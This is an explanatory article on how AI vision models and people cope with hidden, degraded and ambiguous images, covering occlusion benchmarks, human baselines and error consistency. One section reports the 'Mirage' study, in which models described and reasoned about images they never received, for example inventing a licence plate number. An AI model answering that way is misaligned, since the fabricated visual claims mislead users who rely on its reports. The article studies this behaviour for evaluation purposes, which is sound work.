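# How AI vision systems handle hidden, degraded and ambiguous images

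## What hidden, degraded and ambiguous images ask of a viewer

A branch hides the left half of the first digit on a speed-limit sign. The second digit is clearly a 0. The visible half of the first digit has two curves bulging to the right, so it could be a 3, an 8 or, less plausibly, a 5. Drivers deal with such signs all the time and rarely notice that they are inferring anything. AI vision systems, the computer programs that label images or answer questions about them, must also work from incomplete evidence, and a growing body of research tests how they handle it.

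### Occlusion, degradation and ambiguity

Occlusion occurs when one object, the occluder, covers part of another from the camera's viewpoint. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures its extent by the occlusion rate, the number of an object's pixels that lie behind the occluder divided by the number that the whole object would fill. The rate depends on which object one counts. If leaves cover half of the first digit on a speed-limit sign, they cover perhaps a tenth of the whole sign, but that tenth can include the part needed to tell 30 from 80.

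A degraded image has lost detail. It may be blurred or noisy, or it may show the object only as scattered fragments or a silhouette. Unlike in occlusion, nothing covers the object, and this difference matters because an occluder is itself evidence. *Amodal Completion Revisited* (Gerbino, 2020) describes a demonstration by the psychologist Albert Bregman, who drew the same fragments of letters with and without an occluder in the gaps. Without the occluder, the fragments look like odd, separate shapes. With it, they become letters that anyone can read, although no part of any letter has been added. The occluder shows which edges belong to the letters and which are only the places where the occluder begins.

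An ambiguous image can be read in two or more ways, even if it is sharp and complete. The standard example is the duck-rabbit, a line drawing in which the duck's bill doubles as the rabbit's ears. Psychologists call such a picture bistable because people see one animal at a time and switch between them. Both answers are correct. The road sign's ambiguity is more troublesome because only one number is painted on it and the photograph does not show which.

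Deliberate attacks and ambiguous questions are related but separate problems. Someone may alter an image or a sign to make a model err, often in ways that hardly affect how a person interprets it. A question may also be ambiguous even when the picture is clear, as when someone asks for the colour of "the car" in a photograph of two cars.

### Weighing evidence against expectation

In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. The image on the retina fits more than one scene, he argued, so the visual system must draw on what it already knows. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, set out the modern version, which rests on a rule of probability named after Thomas Bayes:

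P(reading | pixels) ∝ P(pixels | reading) × P(reading)

The left side is the probability of a reading, such as "30", once the viewer has seen the image. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of getting pixels like these if that reading were true. The last term, the expectation or prior, is the probability of the reading before the viewer saw the image.

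An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works on the sign. The visible half of the digit fits a 3 and an 8 equally well, at 0.9, and a 5 poorly, at 0.3. (These need not add up to 1, since each is the chance of seeing those pixels if that digit were the real one.) In a town, the expectations are 0.7 for a limit of 30, 0.1 for 80 and 0.2 for 50. Multiplying each fit by its expectation gives 0.63 for 30, 0.09 for 80 and 0.06 for 50. These sum to 0.78, so the probability that the limit is 30 is 0.63 divided by 0.78, or about 0.81. On a motorway the expectations are different, so the same pixels lead to a different answer.

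| Reading | Fit to the visible half | Expectation in town | Probability in town | Expectation on motorway | Probability on motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The pixels make 50 less likely but don't help distinguish 30 from 80, so the town viewer, who thought 30 seven times as likely as 80 before looking, still thinks so afterwards. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, state the general rule that the more uncertain the data, the more the prior influences the interpretation. They add that some expectations hold nearly everywhere, such as the assumption that light comes from above, while others depend on the setting. People are more likely to see the duck-rabbit as a duck when a flock of ducks is beside it, just as the town or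 the motorway affects how they read the sign.

If the wind lifts the branch and reveals bare white paint where the left half of an 8 would be, the fit of 80 and of 50 drops to, say, 0.01 each. On the motorway, the probability of 30 then rises from 0.06 to 0.83, despite the strong expectation against it. While the leaves were in place, the missing strokes did not count against the 8, because the leaves accounted for their absence. Kersten and colleagues discuss this as "explaining away". Much of handling occlusion correctly is treating an absence as strong evidence only when nothing blocks the view.

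A viewer who follows the rule perfectly will still make mistakes. An answer with a probability of 0.81 is wrong on roughly one such sign in five, and a temporary limit of 30 at motorway roadworks would mislead anyone who relied on the motorway column. Kersten and colleagues point out that the ideal observer makes the best guesses only on average, and that the most probable reading is not always the best one to act on, because some errors do more harm than others. A driver who mistakes an 80 for a 30 annoys the drivers behind, but the opposite mistake can kill someone, so there is a case for slowing down until the next sign even when the probability of an 80 is 0.84.

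### Amodal completion

People seldom experience a half-hidden object as a fragment. *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception* (Nanay, 2018) gives the example of a cat behind a picket fence, which people see as a cat rather than a row of separate strips. Amodal completion is perceiving or inferring the whole of an object when only part of it is visible. The classic work on it comes from Albert Michotte and Gaetano Kanizsa. Michotte presented the phenomenon with Luke Burke at a congress in Stockholm in 1951, and Kanizsa gave the process its present name. "Amodal" means that the completed part has no colour or other visual quality, so the viewer takes the hidden parts of the cat to be there without seeing any fur on them.

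Michotte's best-known demonstration uses a triangle with gaps or kinks in the middle of its sides. When a pencil covers the faulty region, the figure looks like an ordinary, complete triangle, even to the person who has just put the pencil there and knows about the flaws. In *A Conceptual Playground Between Perception and Cognition*, van Lier and Ekroll (2020) argue that completion is hard to classify as either perception or cognition because nobody can literally see a hidden region, yet the impression persists, like an illusion, even when the viewer knows it is false.

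Gerbino also concludes from the triangle that in amodal completion, people complete a model of the object that the visible parts suggest. Textbooks often define amodal completion as the perception of an object's hidden parts. He thinks this "deeply wrong", because the hidden parts are lost to the viewer and the completed figure may not match them. Completion also has limits. If a cover hides one square of a checkerboard and the edges of its neighbours, the interrupted edges join behind the cover and people perceive a cross instead of the missing square. Likewise, people perceive the outline of a half-covered face continuing behind the cover, but they do not perceive the second eye and rely on knowledge of faces to say that it is there.

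Researchers dispute how far such knowledge enters perception itself. One camp holds that completion follows the geometry of the image, continuing smooth contours or preferring simple and symmetrical shapes. In *Amodal completion across the brain*, Thielen, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested geometry against knowledge with pictures of fruit and vegetables behind a black bar. For a banana, both suggest one long object. For an apple, the contours suggest a single, very long apple, while knowledge of apples suggests two short ones. The researchers scanned 34 people and looked for a reduced brain response when the uncovered picture matched the completion. In an area involved in recognising objects, they found the reduction both for shapes that fitted the geometry and for shapes that fitted the knowledge. They found neither effect in the early visual cortex. These results favour an account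 in which both geometry and knowledge shape completion, at least for familiar objects. The road sign may involve the same conflict, since a preference for closed, symmetrical shapes would complete the visible curves as an 8 and knowledge of towns would complete them as a 3.

### From pixels to an answer

Kersten and colleagues observe that a network trained on enough examples to make few errors can end up choosing the answer Bayes' rule would give, without representing likelihoods or expectations anywhere. If most of the signs in its training images read 30, that imbalance can bias its answers toward 30. Designs differ in how they bring the hidden region into the calculation.

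A convolutional network passes small filters, each a grid of learned numbers, across the whole image. The early filters respond to edges and curves, later layers combine those responses over wider areas, and the last layer gives a score to every label on a fixed list. An image classifier of this kind outputs the label with the highest score, so it always produces one. Every position in the image must hold a pixel value, so the input cannot have a hole in it. When leaves cover a digit, they go in as texture and outline, and later layers blend them with the digit. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed the effect of filling in missing areas by blacking out small squares of photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled a flatworm "crossword puzzle", evidently because of the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image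 blacked out, its labels mostly had little to do with what was left. Retraining it on images with half of the squares removed greatly reduced the problem, so the problem came partly from what the network had learned and not from convolution alone.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An operation called self-attention then gives every token information from all the others, in proportions that depend on their content. The red rim of the sign can therefore influence how a distant digit is processed, and a leafy patch can receive little weight. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports that with a random half of each image blacked out, a small transformer still identified 70% of the objects, against 0.1% for a ResNet-50 of about the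 same size. In the transformer's later layers, attention was concentrated on the uncovered patches. These models date from 2021, however, and black squares only roughly approximate leaves. Jain and colleagues showed that a transformer can also leave out unwanted patches entirely if their tokens are deleted, but someone must first know which patches to delete. The leaves in an ordinary road photograph aren't marked, so their tokens are processed with the rest.

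A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible writing, describes the standard design. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, produces tokens, a small projector converts them into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from the image tokens and the question together. Each token can cover a large area. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B reduces a single view of 448 by 448 pixels to 256 tokens, or one for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. On a distant sign, leaf, digit and background can all fall into one such square. Other models keep more detail. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts images at their original resolution and produces more tokens for larger ones.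 In either case, the language model receives tokens for leaves where the sign is hidden, and it adds expectations learned from text in which some speed limits are more common than others.

The wording of a question can change the route image information takes to the answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave a model one picture but replaced its internal activity at the question tokens with activity recorded on a different picture. When the task was to name an object in a photograph, 97% of the answers still matched the original picture, so the model was drawing on the image tokens directly. When the task was to say whether one object lay left or right of another, 91% matched the substituted picture, so the information had passed through the question tokens first. Giving the model a list of permitted answers shifted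 object naming partly onto this second route, with almost no change in accuracy. A model may therefore use somewhat different routes to answer a multiple-choice question and an open question about the same sign.

### Five kinds of failure

Wrong answers about such images fall into five kinds:

- Failing to recognise the visible part, as when a model takes the curves of the digit for a letter B.
- Failing to infer the hidden part, as when it describes the curves correctly but cannot name any digit that would complete them.
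- Treating one of several readings as the only one, as when it finds the duck and denies that the drawing can show a rabbit.
- Answering from expectation against the picture, as when it reports 30 in a town although an uncovered sign plainly reads 80.
- Answering when the image does not settle the matter, as when it states a speed limit although leaves hide both digits.

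## How the tests are built and how people are compared with models

A benchmark is a fixed set of images and questions with an answer key. To build one that tests how well a model reads speed-limit signs behind leaves, researchers could photograph overgrown signs or paste leaves over photographs of clean ones. They must also decide what to ask, which answers to accept and whose performance to compare with the model's. Each choice can raise or lower the score even if the model stays the same.

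### Real and pasted occluders

Pasting something over a photograph lets the tester choose which object to cover and how much of it, and the original photograph shows exactly what is underneath. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) took photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as boats, chairs and dogs, and covered them with small image patches ("stickers") or geometric shapes at five levels of intensity. They wanted the results to look unnatural because models are now trained on huge collections of web images, which include plenty of blurred and noisy ones. A good score on an older test of blur may therefore only show that the model was trained on blurred images.

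A pasted star has hard edges, casts no shadow and hangs in mid-air, so a model may fail because of those oddities rather than because part of the object is missing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested how much such artefacts matter for objects cut out of one picture and pasted onto increasingly unrelated backgrounds. After adjustment for placement, size, background and choice of object, accuracy fell by a median of 0.585 percentage points per 100 steps of distance in a sample of 30,000 composites. Adjusting also for the jumps in colour and brightness along the pasted edges changed that to 0.583, so the edges explained almost none of the decline. By contrast, adjusting for the choice of objects removed about a third of the decline in the main data.

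Real occluders, such as those in the IRUO benchmark, avoid these artefacts, but nobody can see what they hide. This is often harmless when the task is to name an object, since annotators will agree that a half-hidden dog is a dog. If the question is about the hidden part, annotators have to guess, and the answer key records their guesses instead of facts. Testers can avoid this problem by rendering the scene on a computer, photographing it again without the occluder, or using video in which the object later comes into view.

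A sensible answer can be marked wrong even when the answer key is certainly correct. Suppose leaves pasted over an 80 sign make the first digit equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. The correct answer in the key is still 80, so a model that answers 30 because the sign is in a town loses the point, even though it weighed the evidence correctly. Testers therefore need to show that the covered image still contains enough information to determine the answer. Li and colleagues did this by retraining a large vision transformer. It originally identified 24.6% of the objects under stickers and 64.4% of those under shapes. After further training on images with the same distortions, it identified 67.4% and 89.8%, so the images contained enough information to identify at least that many. They suspect that the retrained model relied on cues that people would not use, so its results do not show how many of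 the objects a person could identify.

The same transformer scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, which serve as the matched control. Without them, the 24.6% would be hard to interpret, because a model that can't read an unobstructed 80 will also fail when leaves cover part of it. A stricter design adds a third version, with the same leaves pasted beside the number instead of on it. If the score falls there too, the clutter is causing the drop, not the missing strokes.

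### Answer formats and grading

Blind guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options and about 6% with the 16 categories of *LAION-C*. A simple correction makes such scores comparable:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for guessing, a score of 60% on yes/no questions becomes 20%, while 60% on four-option questions becomes 47%. Yes/no questions also reward a habit of agreeing. If "yes" is the correct answer to 70% of the questions, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. Testers can prevent this by asking the same question about the matched control, where the answer is "no", and giving credit only when both answers are right.

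The answer options in a multiple-choice question can help or constrain a model. If the options for a sign are 30, 50 and 80, the model can rule out 40, and it cannot abstain unless the list includes "impossible to tell". In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the format on 192 questions from four benchmarks, asking each question once with two options and once with the original set of two to five. With the original sets, accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower for people and 18 to 26 points lower for models.

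Guessing is almost useless when a test asks for free-form answers, but someone has to decide whether "thirty", "30 mph" and "probably 30" all match the answer key. Researchers often use another language model for this. It is cheap and can handle differences in wording, but it makes mistakes, and its instructions can change what the test measures in ways that are easy to miss.

### Questions that models can answer without the image

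A model can sometimes answer a question about an image from the wording of the question alone. Asked for the speed limit on a residential street, it can reply "30" without looking at the photograph and will usually be right. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tested the extent of this by leaving out the images. They use the term "mirage reasoning" for cases where a model describes an image it never received and reasons from that description without showing doubt.

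The researchers first wrote 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them as plain text, without images, to models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered as though they had an image more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Models answered as though they had an image less often in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces.

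GPT-5 graded the replies, including its own. It was instructed to flag any reply that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every unflagged reply counted as a mirage. The mirage rate therefore covers somewhat more than the definition does, since a one-word reply such as "Mars" would count although it describes nothing.

The second experiment used six established benchmarks, three medical and three general. Four models answered the questions with the images and again without them, and were not told that anything was missing. Asadi and colleagues divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average across the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

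These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with options A to E, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly without them, or 44%. That is a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting 20 percentage points from both accuracies to account for guessing lowers the score to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision. The paper states that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded what the images added, but its counts from a later step do not fully support this. In that step, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.8 points, slightly more than its accuracy without them.

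A third experiment showed that a model can do well on an image benchmark using only the text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the large vision-language models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in this particular question set, an advantage the radiologists did not have, so its higher score is very little evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

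To find questions that a model can answer without the image, testers have often told the model that the image is missing and asked it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when researchers left the image out without saying so, on all three benchmarks where they compared the two. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present, but acknowledge that this is an inference. The instruction might also make the model more cautious. Either way, testers who announce that the image is missing will overlook some of these questions.

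Asadi and colleagues' remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On three benchmarks this removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Luck accounts for part of that, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions even if the wording gave no clues. The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing, presumably because the wording of many of them suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the filtered sets only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

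Other questions are much harder to answer without the image. Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two options and withheld the images. The accuracy of the 20 models they tested fell to between 49% and 60%, close to chance. A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up that labels responses by comparing the two answers, therefore treats the label as a proxy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has brought mirage reasoning into the dispute over whether such systems understand what they see. Asadi and colleagues claim only that common benchmarks often cannot show whether models used the images, not that models never use them.

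### What makes a human baseline fair

A score of 75% on covered signs could be poor or excellent, depending on how people do on the same pictures. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced visual benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score at all. Another 28 or so gave one without stating how many people took part. Only one reported a time limit, and only one reported the screen resolution.

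One study tested whether viewing time and question timing matter by having 153 people answer the same questions under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, roughly long enough for one glance, or for as long as the participant wanted. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it.

| Viewing condition | Image visible for | Question shown first | Accuracy with two options, 960 questions | Accuracy with original options, 192 questions |
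|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | No | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| Guided search | As long as wanted | Yes | 81.0% | 57.8% |

Of the 20 models, 13 beat the people who got only a glimpse of the image, but only six beat those who knew the question and took their time. The other seven could therefore be called superhuman or not depending on how the people were tested, which most papers don't report. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard because it is closest to how models are tested.

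A human baseline is not a ceiling on human ability. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs, the published human score is 98.95%, but the participants in guided search scored 60.6% with only two options to choose from. Kang and colleagues suspect that many of the details were too small to make out on a fixed-size display without zooming. A model that receives such a photograph at full resolution has an advantage unrelated to inference.

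The human baseline also depends on who takes the test, and with only a few participants, one careless person can shift the score. Researchers can use the average, the best performer or a majority vote, which are different baselines. Li and colleagues, for example, tested 19 people in a laboratory and compared the best person with the best model in each condition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists details that would be equally useful in vision research: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between the people's test and the model's.

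Choosing questions because people pass them can also inflate the human score. If a panel tries 1,000 questions and the benchmark's makers keep only the 600 it got right, the panel scores 100% on the finished benchmark. A new panel would score lower, since some of the original correct answers were lucky. Discarding questions that people get wrong is a reasonable way to remove broken ones, but the same panel's score cannot then serve as the human baseline. Similarly, keeping questions because a certain model fails them makes that model look worse than it is.

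### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far their errors coincide, which they call error consistency. It uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that would result if their errors were unrelated, which is p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) for accuracies p1 and p2. A kappa of 0 means the observers agree no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

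If a person names 90 of 100 covered objects correctly and a model names 80, the agreement expected by chance (both right or both wrong) is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 images, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. They then both fail on five images, compared with the two expected by chance.

Kappa depends on accuracy, and its highest possible value falls as the accuracies of the person and the model move apart. The person in the example made only ten errors, so even if the model had failed on all ten of those images, agreement could not have been higher than 0.90, and kappa could not have been higher than 0.62. Kappa also doesn't reflect which wrong answers were given. If a person mistakes a half-hidden 3 for an 8 and a model mistakes it for a 5, that counts as agreement because both are wrong.

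Small samples make estimates of error consistency noisy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that researchers have been trying to measure. They advise using at least 1,000 images and aiming for accuracies around 75%.

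In the 2020 experiments, people and networks saw the same 1,280 pictures, each of which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Consistency, measured by kappa, averaged 0.33 between two people. It was 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. Low consistency is good evidence of different strategies, but high consistency does not prove that the strategies are the same, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

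The measure became widely known through a toolbox called model-vs-human, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) presented in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The toolbox contains 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with noise or low contrast, but none in which one object covers another. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people gave 85,120 answers. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. The researchers kept the exposure brief to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and noted that people might do better with more time.

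The best of the 52 models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they failed on different images than people did. These results are dated, because the models are from 2021 or earlier and none was a vision-language model of the kind described above. The main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than models agree with people, held when Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data. The ranking of the models was less certain, because every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The newer *LAION-C* results show the same pattern at higher accuracy. The best models clearly outscored the best people on images covered with stickers or shapes, but kappa between people and models across the whole test ranged from 0 to 0.4.

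### More accurate but less like primate vision

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks that are better at naming objects are no longer better models of the brain, as they had been for some years. One of their comparisons uses recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses from the network's internal activity, and test the formula on new recordings. The best predictions improved along with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

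A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes, gave a similar result. Of the several hundred networks tested, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019. For the third comparison, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The match again improved with accuracy up to a point and then dropped sharply.

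It is less certain that the match to the brain is getting worse. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, examined more than 600 networks and eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and found that the match improves with more training and then levels off. They plotted the match against the amount of training and the size of the network, not against accuracy, and the curve they fitted can flatten but cannot turn downwards, so it could miss a mild decline. In both studies, greater scale has stopped producing much better models of the brain.

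A model's accuracy and its similarity to people can diverge because a label can be predicted from many things besides the object. To tell a boat from a car, a network has to learn some of the features that people use, so accuracy and similarity increase together at first. Later gains can come from cues that people ignore, such as the background textures and even watermarks that Linsley and colleagues mention, which happen to go with certain labels in the photographs. A network that guesses the speed limit on a covered sign from the style of the surrounding houses might beat most drivers on a benchmark but be useless in another country.

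Arithmetic also limits error consistency, because a model that outperforms people must be right on some images that they get wrong. If people score 80% and a model scores 98%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even if every one of the model's errors is also a human error. A low kappa then reflects the model's higher accuracy as much as any difference in method.

Linsley and colleagues reversed some of the divergence by training networks to rely on the regions that people had marked, which also improved the networks' predictions of activity in the monkeys' neurons. Those networks were image classifiers, and the evidence on vision-language models is more mixed. The most accurate model that Kang and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 2026, scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people in guided search, yet its errors overlapped with theirs more than any other model's did. The overlap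 was still modest. The closest matches between any model and the majority answer of a group of people had a kappa of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person in guided search and the rest.

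## Recognising objects that are partly covered

A viewer can recognise a bus half hidden behind a tree if the visible half is enough to tell it from a car or a lorry, even without knowing what the hidden half looks like. Most research on this task uses image classifiers, which for years did much worse than people. The best classifiers now come close to people on many occluders and beat them on some, but they still have particular trouble with thin, scattered occluders such as fences and leaves.

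### Why covering an object causes errors

Covering part of an object hides information that could help identify it, and the effect on recognition depends on which part is covered. A bus is still easy to recognise with a side panel covered, but two models of car may differ only in the grille and lights, so covering those can make them impossible to tell apart. People lose this information too, so some drop in accuracy is unavoidable.

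The covering object also adds misleading evidence. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated this effect from the loss of visible detail by covering photographs of 196 kinds of car with either plain grey patches or cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. Grey and leafy patches of the same shape hide the same amount of the car, so any extra errors under the leafy patches must come from the leaves. A vision transformer trained on uncovered cars lost more accuracy under vegetation and rubble than under grey patches. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model highlighted the visible parts of the car when the patches were grey, but often highlighted the vegetation or rubble when those covered the car.

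The less of an object is visible, the more its surroundings can affect how a vision system identifies it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* with object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. In some places the detector missed the elephant or labelled it a chair. The elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch, causing the detector to miss a cup and some books and to label a chair as a couch.

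The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps. At 20.6% of the positions, the boxes and labels for the original objects no longer closely matched the earlier ones. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. Most, but not all, of the disruption therefore involved some overlap.

In one example, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat changed the label to "cat". When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random values, the label became "dog". The later layers of a convolutional network combine features over wide areas, so the label for one box can depend on pixels well beyond the object.

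Detectors also have a weakness that classifiers lack. They propose many overlapping boxes and discard any that overlap a higher-scoring one. If an occluder lowers one box's score, a box it had suppressed can reappear, and this may cause further changes across the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, and add that the hard edges of pasted objects may have contributed. Their detectors are eight years old, so the error rates are a poor guide to current ones.

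### People and convolutional networks in 2019

People far outperformed three convolutional networks at recognising partly covered vehicles in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019). The test used 500 photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the images, these objects hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle. People scored 93.3%. The networks, which were trained only on uncovered vehicles, scored 50% to 63%, compared with 90% to 95% when nothing was pasted over the vehicles.

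The human score is generous. The 25 participants could type any name, with no time limit and without knowing that there were only five categories. The researchers discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 answers that fitted none of the categories or more than one. Counting all the discarded answers as errors would lower the human score to about 73%. That would be too harsh, since the networks had to choose one of the five categories, but the true gap between humans and networks probably lies between the two estimates.

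Zhu and colleagues also tested an add-on that restores missing features from a memory of whole objects. Other researchers had developed it for objects behind uniform masks. It raised a network's accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when uniform masks covered the objects, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% when pasted objects did. They concluded that a network that handles uniform masks may not handle real occluders. They suggest that a uniform mask mostly deactivates parts of the network, while a cat in front of a car activates features for fur. The add-on also lowered accuracy on uncovered vehicles, from 85.4% to 77.7%, so its memory may have been too small for these images.

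### The IRUO benchmark

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) benchmark, which uses occlusion recorded by a camera, whereas the 2019 occluders were real objects pasted onto the images. The researchers cropped about 88,000 images of 23 classes of object, many of them animals, from OVIS, a collection of videos of objects passing in front of one another. OVIS already labels each object as uncovered, up to 50% hidden or more than 50% hidden. The researchers split the collection by video rather than by image so that the same individual object would not appear in both training and testing.

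The researchers first trained every network on ImageNet and then on uncovered IRUO images. For the comparison with people, they chose 552 test images, eight for each class at each level of occlusion, and left out small or blurred ones. Twenty people labelled 200 images each, narrowing down the answer through a series of menus so that they did not have to remember all 23 classes. The researchers removed two people who did consistently worse than others on the same images.

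| Observer | Type | Uncovered | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 participants | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | Transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | Transformer | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Convolutional | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
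| CompositionalNet | Built for occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

(Mixup and CutMix are training methods that combine two pictures, by blending them or by pasting part of one into the other.)

Swin, a transformer from 2021, trailed people by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points on the covered objects. That is a difference of about five images out of the 184 at each level, too few to establish who is better. The result also depends on the choice of images, because the researchers set the limits on blur and size so that the best networks would score about 90% on uncovered objects. On the full test set, which includes small and blurred images, Swin's accuracy on objects that were more than half hidden was 59.7%, but nobody tested people on that set.

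Kassaw and colleagues also used IRUO to test whether pasted occluders can replace real ones. They covered the uncovered images with boxes of various kinds or with cut-out objects, and ranked 14 combinations of network and training method on each version. The rankings were very similar to those for real occlusion, but the scores differed. On objects more than half hidden, Swin with Mixup scored between 73% and 79% with pasted occluders, compared with 59.7% with real ones. Pasted occluders can therefore show which network is better, but they may make all of them look more dependable than they are.

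### Fences, leaves and snow

Two occluders that hide the same share of an object can affect recognition very differently. In a further IRUO experiment, Swin nearly matched people when solid grey boxes covered most of an object, but did clearly worse than people when grids or slanted lines covered as much. In another, squares of four pixels or less widened the gap with people much more than squares of eight or 16 pixels. Only five people took part in each experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

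Kassaw and colleagues think the cause is how transformers cut an image into patches. A large box fills some patches and leaves others clean, so the network can use the clean ones. A fine grid mixes the occluder into nearly every patch, as leaves in front of a road sign often do. Kassaw's later dissertation, *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (2025), reports that adding learned inputs designed to filter out such occluders improved transformers' accuracy on the objects behind them.

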